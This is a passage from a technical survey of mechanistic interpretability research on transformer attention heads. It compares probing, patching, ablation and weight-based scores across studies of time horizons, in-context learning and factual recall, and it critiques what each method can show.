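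Wen and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, a model whose first layer passes on only bracket type and depth can be optimal at every length only if matched pairs cancel, so that inserting one adds nothing to the sum. Many attention patterns meet this requirement, and most of them don't look like a search for the matching bracket.

Trained models vary in the same way. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head from 40 random starting points, on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. The models predicted at least 97 percent of closing brackets correctly. On one test sequence, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. Sharma and colleagues' models were much more alike, perhaps because their task was harder. Their knockout shows that the pattern matters in the models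 they tested, but not that another model with the same accuracy works the same way.

Similar caution applies to weights. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers can share any one weight matrix and still compute different things, so inspecting a single matrix may not reveal what a model does.

### The time horizon of a sentence

In language models, researchers don't know the right algorithm in advance, so they have to compare several kinds of evidence. Gupta and Shenk do this in *Time in the Residual Stream* for a sentence's time horizon, meaning how far into the future it extends. They studied seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using two sets of sentence pairs. In each explicit pair, the sentences differ only in a phrase such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". In each implicit pair, neither sentence mentions time, but one describes a short activity, such as covering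 seasonal utility costs, and the other a long one, such as developing an estate plan.

At the best layer of each model, linear probes on the residual stream distinguished short from long time horizons with about 99 percent accuracy in both sets. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. This control is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, because shuffling labels sentence by sentence leaves no pattern that a probe could memorise and apply to new sentences. The explicit set uses almost exclusively the same 13 time phrases. If each phrase had a fixed random label, a linear probe could probably learn those labels too. In Gemma2-2B, the explicit probe was most accurate at layer 1 of 26, which suggests that it mostly detected the phrases themselves. The implicit set is better evidence, and its probes were most accurate in later layers.

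Gupta and Shenk also tested whether the information has any effect. They computed a direction $\hat d$ from the average difference between long and short sentences, and during a short sentence they replaced only the component along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{short}} + \big[(h_{\text{long}} - h_{\text{short}})\cdot \hat d\,\big]\,\hat d$$

Gupta and Shenk measured how much the model's output changed using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. In six models it was between about 0.001 and 0.1. So these models don't simply ignore this direction, although the divergence doesn't show whether the output moved towards what a longer horizon would call for. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was at least 100,000 times smaller, while replacing the whole residual stream had a normal effect. Gupta and Shenk can't tell whether Llama represents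 time differently or the run had an error, and they say the run needs repeating.

### Five scores for every head

Three scores measure whether a head represents the horizon: the accuracy of a probe on the head's output, the head's contribution along the time direction (attribution), and the change in its attention entropy between short and long sentences. Two causal scores measure whether the head affects the model's output: the effect of patching in the head's output from a long sentence, and the effect of ablating the head. The table gives rank correlations over all of a model's heads for the explicit sentences.

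| Scores compared | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma2-2B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and attribution | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Probe and entropy | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Attribution and entropy | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Patching and ablation | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.66 | −0.12 |
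| Probe and patching | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Probe and ablation | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Probe accuracy correlates fairly well with attribution, at 0.35 to 0.69. The two causal scores correlate with each other at 0.23 to 0.66 in every model except Pythia. The correlations between the first two measures and the causal scores are only 0.04 to 0.31. Gupta and Shenk conclude that the heads that encode the horizon are mostly different from the heads that use it.

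Of these scores, entropy shift is the closest to the attention shifts that researchers measure by deleting words. It correlates with probe accuracy at 0.18 to 0.59, so it seems to belong with the scores for representation, though mainly in Llama, Gemma and Pythia. In the four Qwen models, entropy shift correlates with probe accuracy at 0.18 to 0.24, hardly more strongly than patching, a causal score, which correlates with it at 0.15 to 0.31.

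The table doesn't include the correlation between entropy shift and either causal score, and we can't calculate it from the correlations it does include. In Pythia, entropy shift correlates with probe accuracy at 0.59, and probe accuracy correlates with ablation at 0.19. Given only those two figures, the correlation between entropy shift and ablation could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.90.

One case suggests that attention scores can miss important heads. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear), used ablation to find a head in layer 30 that had not stood out on any of six other measures, including entropy. A single head can't show how often this happens.

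### How separate are the two families?

Gupta and Shenk also compared the ten heads with the highest patching scores with the ten that probes read best. For explicit sentences, six models had no head on both lists, and the seventh had one. If the two rankings were unrelated, the lists would share an average of 0.5 heads in Gemma, which has 208 heads, and 0.06 in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600. No overlap would therefore be the most likely result, and a weak positive correlation would often produce it too. For implicit sentences, the lists shared three heads in Gemma and two in Qwen3-14B, more than expected by chance.

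A more serious problem is that probes can read the horizon from nearly every head. The median accuracy was between 93 and 98 percent, depending on the model, so the top ten may be only a percentage point or two better than hundreds of other heads. Gupta and Shenk note that the top fifteen heads have more than twelve distinct accuracies, so ties don't explain the result, but small differences can still be noise. With 3,000 test sentences, for example, an accuracy of 98 percent has a standard error of about a quarter of a point.

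Many heads with high causal scores therefore probably encode the horizon too, although it can't be read out from them quite as well as from the top ten. The data show that how well the horizon can be read out from a head is a poor guide to the head's importance, but not that the important heads lack the information.

The causal rankings have the opposite problem, because most heads have very little effect. In Qwen3-14B, patching changed the output measure by at least 0.01 for only 2.9 percent of heads, compared with 72 percent of MLPs. A rank correlation over all 1,600 heads therefore mostly compares the order of negligible effects. Gemma is an exception, since about equal shares of its heads and MLPs reached the threshold.

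Agreement between the two causal scores, patching and ablation, also falls as the Qwen models get larger, from 0.56 to 0.23. Gupta and Shenk suggest that larger models spread the computation over more heads that can partly replace each other, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. In Qwen3-14B, patching agrees with ablation (0.23) only slightly better than with probe accuracy (0.20).

Noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything, so noise may explain some of the gap between the families. As a rough estimate, we can use the agreement between two scores of the same family as a measure of their reliability. The highest correlation we can expect between families is then the square root of the product of the two agreements. For Llama this limit is $\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.52} \approx 0.60$, and the observed correlations are 0.24 and 0.18. For Gemma the limit is 0.63, and the observed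 correlations are 0.04 and 0.22. Noise of this kind doesn't explain the gap in these two models. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-14B, where the limit is only 0.39 and the observed correlations are 0.20 and 0.07. Llama's odd patching result concerned the residual stream, not single heads, but it casts some doubt on Llama's attribution scores, which use a time direction.

Removing heads in the order of each ranking would be a more direct comparison. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) did this with heads ranked by how well they align with human brain activity, another score that involves no intervention. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, 2.4 percent of the total, reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5 percent to below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing heads in order of brain alignment did about as much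 damage as removing random ones.

Combining the two kinds of score may work better than using either alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many features and ablated some of them while the model judged statements true or false. Ablating features that both a probe and the output's gradient had picked out changed the verdict far more often than ablating features that only the probe had picked out. Ablating the shared features still changed only 8 percent of the verdicts on 840 statements.

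### Evidence from a model's own mistakes

Pythia-12B fits the general pattern least well. Its two causal scores are slightly negatively correlated, and its best-encoding heads largely overlap with its causal ones if the threshold for a causal effect is set below 0.005. But it also provides a simple example of a model failing to use what it encodes. Probes read the horizon of explicit sentences from its activations with 99.0 percent accuracy, yet when Gupta and Shenk asked the model to label such sentences "short" or "long", after two solved examples, it was right only 62.7 percent of the time. It may have had trouble with the format of the question.

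Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied such failures systematically. Their prompts assign a word to each of two keys, for example "apple" to the first and "banana" to the second, with filler text after each, and then ask for the first. Models often gave a wrong word from the list of possible answers. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right word 74 percent of the time, against about 2 percent by chance. The reasoning behind this test is that if $V$ is the right word, $H$ the activations, $f(H)$ the probe's guess and $Y$ the model's answer, then

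$$I(V;H) - I(V;Y) \;\ge\; I(V;f(H)) - I(V;Y),$$

because a probe can't extract more information than the activations contain. If the probe's guesses tell us more about the right word than the model's answers do, the model has left some information unused.

This evidence doesn't depend on an ablation removing exactly the intended information, but it doesn't rule out that the model partly uses that information. The final layer's activations determine the logits, so the probe may sometimes have detected a correct answer whose logit was just below the highest.

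## Heads that represent a concept and heads that produce the answer

In the time-horizon study, most of the heads that probes read best did not affect the output. Researchers have found a similar split in models that work out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty". Nothing in the prompt mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the relation from the word pairs and apply it to "clean". One method looks for heads that make the model more likely to answer "dirty", and another looks for heads whose output is similar across prompts that share the same relation. In large models, the two methods rank almost entirely different heads highest.

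### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used activation patching to find the heads that push towards the answer. The method needs pairs of intact and corrupted prompts, such as this one from Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Intact | hot → cold, big → small, clean → |
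| Corrupted | house → cold, eagle → small, clean → |

The corrupted examples have no consistent relation, so the model is less likely to answer "dirty". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt but replaces one head's output at the last position with that head's average output over many intact antonym prompts. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 0.02 to 0.10, the head's effect on this prompt is 0.08. Averaging over prompts and tasks gives the head's average indirect effect:

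$$\mathrm{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\Big[P(y \mid \tilde p,\; h := \bar h^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the set of tasks, $\tilde P_t$ contains the corrupted prompts for task $t$, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar h^{\,t}$ is the head's average output on intact prompts for that task.

In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest scores. The sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts is the function vector for antonyms. They added such vectors to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model and tested six tasks, including plurals and translation into French. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent with no examples in the prompt, and from 39.1 to 90.8 percent with examples whose answers had been shuffled. These figures cover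 only questions that the model gets right when it has ten correctly answered examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary prose such as "When I think of x, I usually", which GPT-J continued with the antonym 61 percent of the time with the vector and never without it.

A function vector seems to specify an operation that later layers carry out. It doesn't just raise the logits of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues multiplied the antonym vector by the unembedding matrix, the top tokens included "negate" and "wrong". They then built a new vector to match the 100 highest-ranked tokens, and it reached only 4.8 percent accuracy, compared with 48.2 percent for the original. Adding a function vector in the late layers also has little effect.

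Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, supports this with a related vector, the difference between average activations with and without examples. In 10 of 72 task-model combinations, adding the vector produced the right answer reasonably often, but applying the unembedding to the unmodified model's intermediate layers hardly ever placed that answer among the top ten tokens. A small nonlinear probe could recover the answer in five of these ten cases, and no decoder that Nadaf tried could find it in the other five.

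### Induction heads

Before function vectors, induction heads were the leading explanation of how models learn from examples in the prompt. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability that the same token comes next. Two middle-layer heads in GPT-2 small behave this way.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token that an induction head would copy. To find function-vector heads, they used the patching score. The top 2 percent of heads on each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores are related,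 as function-vector heads in most models rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation probably confounded earlier ablation studies. Replacing the outputs of induction heads with their averages lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that also had high patching scores, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as much as it did when they ablated random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

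Which heads matter more also depends on the performance measure. Early work on induction heads measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in three newer models of around three billion parameters. It also found that induction heads matter more than usual in models that reuse layers or were built by duplicating them, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends partly on how a model was trained.

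Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Some heads had high induction scores early on that fell as their patching scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction. They suggest that learning induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism.

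### Heads that group prompts by relation

If function vectors represent the idea of an antonym, they should be similar whether the model learns the relation from English examples, French examples or multiple-choice questions. Opiełka and colleagues tested this on four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They used seven relations, each in three formats, with 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in total.

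Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts covered different relations.

To find heads that depend less on format, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They then made a second table with a 1 for every pair that has the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The head's concept score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

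$$\text{concept score}(h) = \rho\big(\text{similarity of outputs},\ \text{same relation}\big)$$

An invented example with two relations, antonyms and plurals, shows what this score measures. Each relation appears in two formats, which makes four prompts and six pairs. Each head's output is the sum of a vector for the relation and a vector for the format, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. The relation vector is three times as long as the format vector in head P, and a third as long in head Q.

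| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, same relation in different formats (2 pairs) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Similarity, different relations in the same format (2 pairs) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Similarity, both different (2 pairs) | 0 | 0 |
| Concept score | 0.87 | 0 |

Head P gets a high score and head Q gets zero, but both heads represent the relation along the same direction in every format, and a linear probe trained on one format would work on the other for either head. The concept score measures whether the relation dominates a head's output, not whether the output contains it. Similarly, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found in experiments that two networks that compute the same difficult function can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only simple features.

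The function vectors' similarities resemble head Q's, so the example affects how to interpret them. It shows that near-orthogonal vectors can still share a linear representation of the relation, if the shared part is small compared with the part that depends on format. Opiełka and colleagues argue, in contrast, that near-orthogonality rules out such a representation.

The table gives the number of heads that appear near the top of both rankings, by concept score and by average indirect effect.

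| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so two unrelated top-20 lists would usually have none in common. Two unrelated top-100 lists would share about two heads, but the actual lists share six. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top-100 lists share 28, compared with about ten expected by chance. The two rankings clearly differ at the very top, but heads that rank high on one are more likely than average to rank high on the other.

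### Steering with the two kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the heads with the highest concept scores and call the sum a concept vector. To test whether it affects the model, they wrote ambiguous prompts with three examples of a relation such as antonyms, then two examples of translation from English to French, then a new word. Models usually translate the new word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave a 49 percent probability to the start of the French word and 2 percent to the antonym "sweet".

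They then added antonym vectors they had extracted from prompts in each format. The table shows which tokens gained most for this word, in percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

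"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French prompts encoded both the language and the relation. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly encoded the punctuation. The concept vector raised "sweet" every time. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts led to Spanish antonyms, which suggests that these vectors strengthen the relation while the prompt determines the language.

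Across all the relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Later layers therefore respond sensibly to the concept heads' output. However, for Llama-3.1-70B the researchers multiplied the vectors by ten before adding them, so the result shows that later layers can use a strong signal but doesn't show how much they rely on the normal one. Concept vectors also had little effect on prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a task already in the prompt but not to start one.

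### Comparison with human brain recordings

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (September 2026), a larger comparison by a team that included three of the same researchers, used abstract patterns instead of word relations. People saw seven icons arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and had to choose the eighth, in this case B. Language models were given the same puzzles in words or symbols, after three solved examples.

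The study scored every head in 17 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in three ways. The patching score estimates the average indirect effect, and the concept score measures whether a head's outputs group by pattern across languages, symbols and question formats. For the brain score, the researchers reused an earlier experiment's recordings of electrical activity at the front of the scalp as people looked at the icons. They calculated how much the average signals differed between each pair of the eight patterns, and correlated these differences with those between the head's outputs.

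Brain scores had almost no correlation with patching scores, with an average of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.077 in any model. Their correlation with concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. As in the time-horizon study, noise probably hides part of any real relationship. The brain score depends on only 28 pairs of patterns. The gradient estimate that the study used for most models had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with full patching in Llama-3.1-70B, although the two methods agreed on 19 of the top 20 heads.

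Removing heads partly avoids this problem. The researchers zeroed heads in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest average gap between the two across the 17 models.

| Heads removed in order of | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
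| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Patching is clearly the best way to find the heads that the models depend on, but removing heads chosen by concept score also did more damage than removing random heads in every model.

#### Novelty and repetition heads

Many of the most brain-like heads attend in one of two ways. Repetition heads attend to items that occur more than once, and novelty heads attend to the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. Novelty heads attend to the same items that people look at. In five of the eight sequence patterns, the item these heads attend to is the correct answer.

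Removing novelty heads nevertheless did less harm than removing random ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell only from 71.5 to 63.5 percent when 800 novelty heads were removed, while removing 800 random heads usually brought it below 50 percent. A random set of 800 will include some heads that the model depends on heavily, and the 800 novelty heads seem to include fewer of them. Function-vector heads also attend to the odd item in those five patterns, so attention to the odd item doesn't distinguish important heads from expendable ones.

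Repetition heads matter somewhat more. Removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 65.0 percent. After the removal, a classifier trained on the outputs of later concept heads still identified the pattern every time. The repetition heads therefore help the model answer, but the concept heads can represent the pattern without them.

Perfect decoding is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The classifier was also right every time after the researchers removed 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers, which lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points. The classifier combined the outputs of more than 70 heads to choose among only eight patterns, so it may still be right when those outputs are considerably damaged. A more sensitive measure is whether the concept heads still group the same prompts together in both question formats. Agreement between the formats rose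 slightly without the repetition heads, from 0.401 to 0.427, and fell by 0.060 without the novelty heads.

The loss of 15 points also complicates the finding that novelty heads hardly matter. The random heads in the main comparison came from all layers, so part of the difference may come from which layers the novelty heads are in rather than what they attend to.

### Two mechanisms, or two partial views of one?

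Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models represent relations in one set of heads and produce answers mainly with another. They suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, or might be a backup that the model doesn't normally need.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) provides some support for a division of labour between heads. It separates heads that help a model recognise the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", from heads that help it choose the right one. Removing each kind affects a different part of performance. Induction heads mostly belong to the first kind. But both kinds affect the output, so the split is between two steps in producing the answer, rather than between heads that represent a concept and heads that produce the answer.

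The strongest evidence for separate mechanisms is that patching doesn't find the concept heads, even across formats. In Llama-3.1-70B, Opiełka and colleagues patched head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts in another. In all six combinations, none of the five heads with the largest effects was among the top five concept heads.

The same experiment also suggests that function-vector heads carry more of the abstract relation than their similarity scores imply. Patching the output of a single head from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23. The later layers could use that output in a format it didn't come from, which is what one would expect of head Q. (Patching into multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect, at most 0.02, so the transfer mostly works in one direction.)

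Patching can also miss heads that matter, because it tests whether one head is enough to restore the answer. Suppose five concept heads each add 1 to a signal, and later layers respond only when the total reaches 3. Patching any one of them into a corrupted prompt has no effect, but removing three on an intact prompt leaves a total of 2, so the later layers stop responding. This could be why concept heads have small patching effects in the word tasks, while removing many of them hurts performance in the pattern task. However, the two tasks are different, and a set containing a fifth of a model's heads may also include many function-vector heads.

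The result of patching also depends on which output the researcher measures. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, patched heads while a model copied words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing". The heads that raised the probability of the next token were mostly different from those that did so for the word's *second* token, one step further ahead. Removing the second group from Llama-2-7B impaired its ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy nonsense. Measuring only the next token would have ranked many of these heads low, although they matter for tasks that depend on meaning.

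The backup explanation fits the pattern task least well, because removing a pure backup should do little harm while the main mechanism still works. The detection explanation is more plausible if the function-vector heads need input from several concept heads at once. Opiełka and colleagues did not study how the two sets interact. One could remove the concept heads as a group and check whether the function-vector heads still produce the right output. One could also remove the function-vector heads first, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers in GPT-2 small, and see whether the concept heads then matter more. A researcher could test whether function-vector heads share a representation of the relation across formats by training a probe on their outputs for open-ended prompts and testing it on multiple-choice ones.

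## Factual knowledge: reading what a head stores from its weights

A model can infer from examples that it should answer with opposites, but its weights must still encode that the opposite of "clean" is "dirty". Similarly, the prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get "Paris" from its weights. Some of those weights may belong to attention heads, and researchers can look for such facts there without running the model on any text.

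### A table from input tokens to output tokens

For any head in a larger model, researchers can compute the same kind of table that Elhage and colleagues used for very small ones:

$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U,$$

where $E$ has one row for each token's embedding and $U$ is the unembedding matrix. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" is how much the head directly raises the logit of "Paris" if it gives "France" all its attention and the vector at that position is still the token's embedding.

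In an invented model with two coordinates, the embeddings are (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Egypt" and (1, 1) for "Chile". The head's output-value part turns any vector (*a*, *b*) into (3*b*, 2*a*), so the head writes (0, 2) for "France", (3, 0) for "Egypt" and (3, 2) for "Chile". The logit of "Paris" is the second coordinate of the head's output, that of "Cairo" is the first, and that of "Santiago" is the average of the two.

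| Token attended to | Paris | Cairo | Santiago |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Egypt | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chile | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The head maps France and Egypt to their capitals, but for Chile it promotes "Cairo" slightly more than "Santiago".

### Scoring every head for a relation

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this table into a relevance score. For a relation such as country to capital, they collect pairs of single tokens and count how often the right answer is among the $k$ highest entries in its row:

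$$\phi = \frac{\text{pairs whose answer is among the top } k}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The invented head scores 2/3 with $k = 1$ and 1 with $k = 2$. For most relations, Elhelo and Geva used $k = 10$ in models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and $k = 25$ in Llama 3.1, which has about 130,000. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15 percent. As a control, they scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of its 1,200 real heads.

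The 20 relations included capitals, antonyms, past tenses and first letters. Often many heads store the same relation. For capitals, 60 heads qualified in GPT-2 XL, 31 in Pythia-12B and 5 in Llama-3.1-8B. The best head in GPT-2 XL had the right capital in its top ten for 98 percent of countries.

Elhelo and Geva checked these scores against what heads do in a running model. They used prompts such as "This is a document about France" and tested whether each head's output promoted "Paris". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the weight-based scores and the prompt-based scores was 0.85 for capitals and 0.86 for antonyms, but only 0.49 for matching products to companies and 0.36 for last letters.

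They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads at the last position of prompts such as "The capital of France is". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | Heads zeroed | Intact model | Without capital heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 45 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-12B | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
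| Llama-3.1-70B | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |

Average accuracy on control tasks changed by at most about one percentage point. That is impressive for a ranking made without the prompts, although Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks whose heads overlap little with the capital heads. Results were weaker for other relations in Llama-3.1-70B. Zeroing 133 heads for countries' languages lowered accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.90, and zeroing 154 heads for pronouns had no effect.

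### Does the model use the stored fact?

The removals show that the models need these heads to name capitals, but not that they need the stored mapping from "France" to "Paris", because zeroing a head removes everything it does. Elhelo and Geva found that many name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium also map countries to capitals. If an earlier MLP had already written "Paris" into the residual stream at "France", such a head might only copy that answer.

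This is more of a concern because, in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP before applying the head's weights. If that MLP adds "Paris" to the embedding of "France", a head that only copies will get a high score for capitals. The comparison with random matrices doesn't rule this out, since random matrices don't copy. The clearest evidence that heads store facts therefore comes from Llama-3.1-70B, where 26 heads qualified for capitals without the MLP, and the best scored 87 percent.

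### What the table leaves out

The table describes what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it will attend to that token. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for copying names. When the model was run, the head promoted the name in 23 percent of cases after "This is a document about", but in 92 percent when the prompt was a list of repeated names. Predicting this difference would require the query-key part of the head, which Elhelo and Geva leave out.

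Some heads promote a word only through a later component. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for MLP neurons that each raise the logit of one token, then for the heads that activate those neurons. One head in GPT-2 Large activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". The table includes only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it would not show this indirect effect.

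The table also assumes that the vectors inside the model use the same directions as the vocabulary matrices. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, calls this assumption the main limitation of such projections. The assumption is probably least accurate in early layers, where Elhelo and Geva found few heads for any relation.

Several newer methods split a head's weights into separate directions instead of summarising the whole table. *Beyond Components* (2025) does this for one of the name movers in GPT-2 small and finds that different directions recognise entities, favour new names and inhibit attention. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that such directions tend to match features the model uses, when the model represents those features linearly. A head with a single label, such as "capital head", can therefore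 have several functions.

### How MLPs and heads share the work of recall

Geva and colleagues used their attention knockout to trace how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J each complete about 1,200 prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They describe three steps in this process.

1. Early MLPs add information about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the last position of the prompt.
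3. Heads at the last position attend to the subject and extract the attribute, "Apple".

For the first step, they multiplied the subject's vector by the unembedding matrix and measured what share of the top 50 tokens, excluding common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, this share was close to half. Switching off early MLPs, ten layers at a time, reduced it by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

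For the third step, they checked whether the top token in a layer's output matched the model's final answer. At least one attention layer's output matched for 68.2 percent of the prompts, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP layers. The answers that attention layers extracted had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so these layers do more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute. But the low rank doesn't prove that the heads supply the fact, because the MLPs may have written it in a form that the heads can read but the unembedding can't.

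The weights partly support the view that heads store facts. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, the answer was among the top ten entries for one of the subject's tokens in some head's table. The other extractions may depend on facts supplied by MLPs, or on mappings that only work on the enriched vector. Giving the attention layers a subject vector from an early layer reduced extraction by up to half, so the heads rely on what the MLPs add.

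Other divisions of labour are possible. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one transformer in which an MLP selects the right attribute and another in which attention heads do so without any MLP. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) studies trained models and finds that early MLPs matter most for recall in GPT-type models, while attention layers matter more in Qwen-based models.

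### Causal tracing and where to edit a fact

Another way to look for a stored fact is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.47, the tracing effect of those layers would be (0.47 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.51.

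*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers with large tracing effects, as they should if those layers store the fact. It used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The correlation between ROME's success and the tracing effect at the same layer was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

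ROME's high success rate can't account for the whole result. Its average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

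They propose that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer may override what another layer contributes. Causal tracing would then show where activations carry the information for a given prompt, and editing would show where changing the weights can control the answer. The layer that causal tracing identifies also seems to depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings the prompt used.

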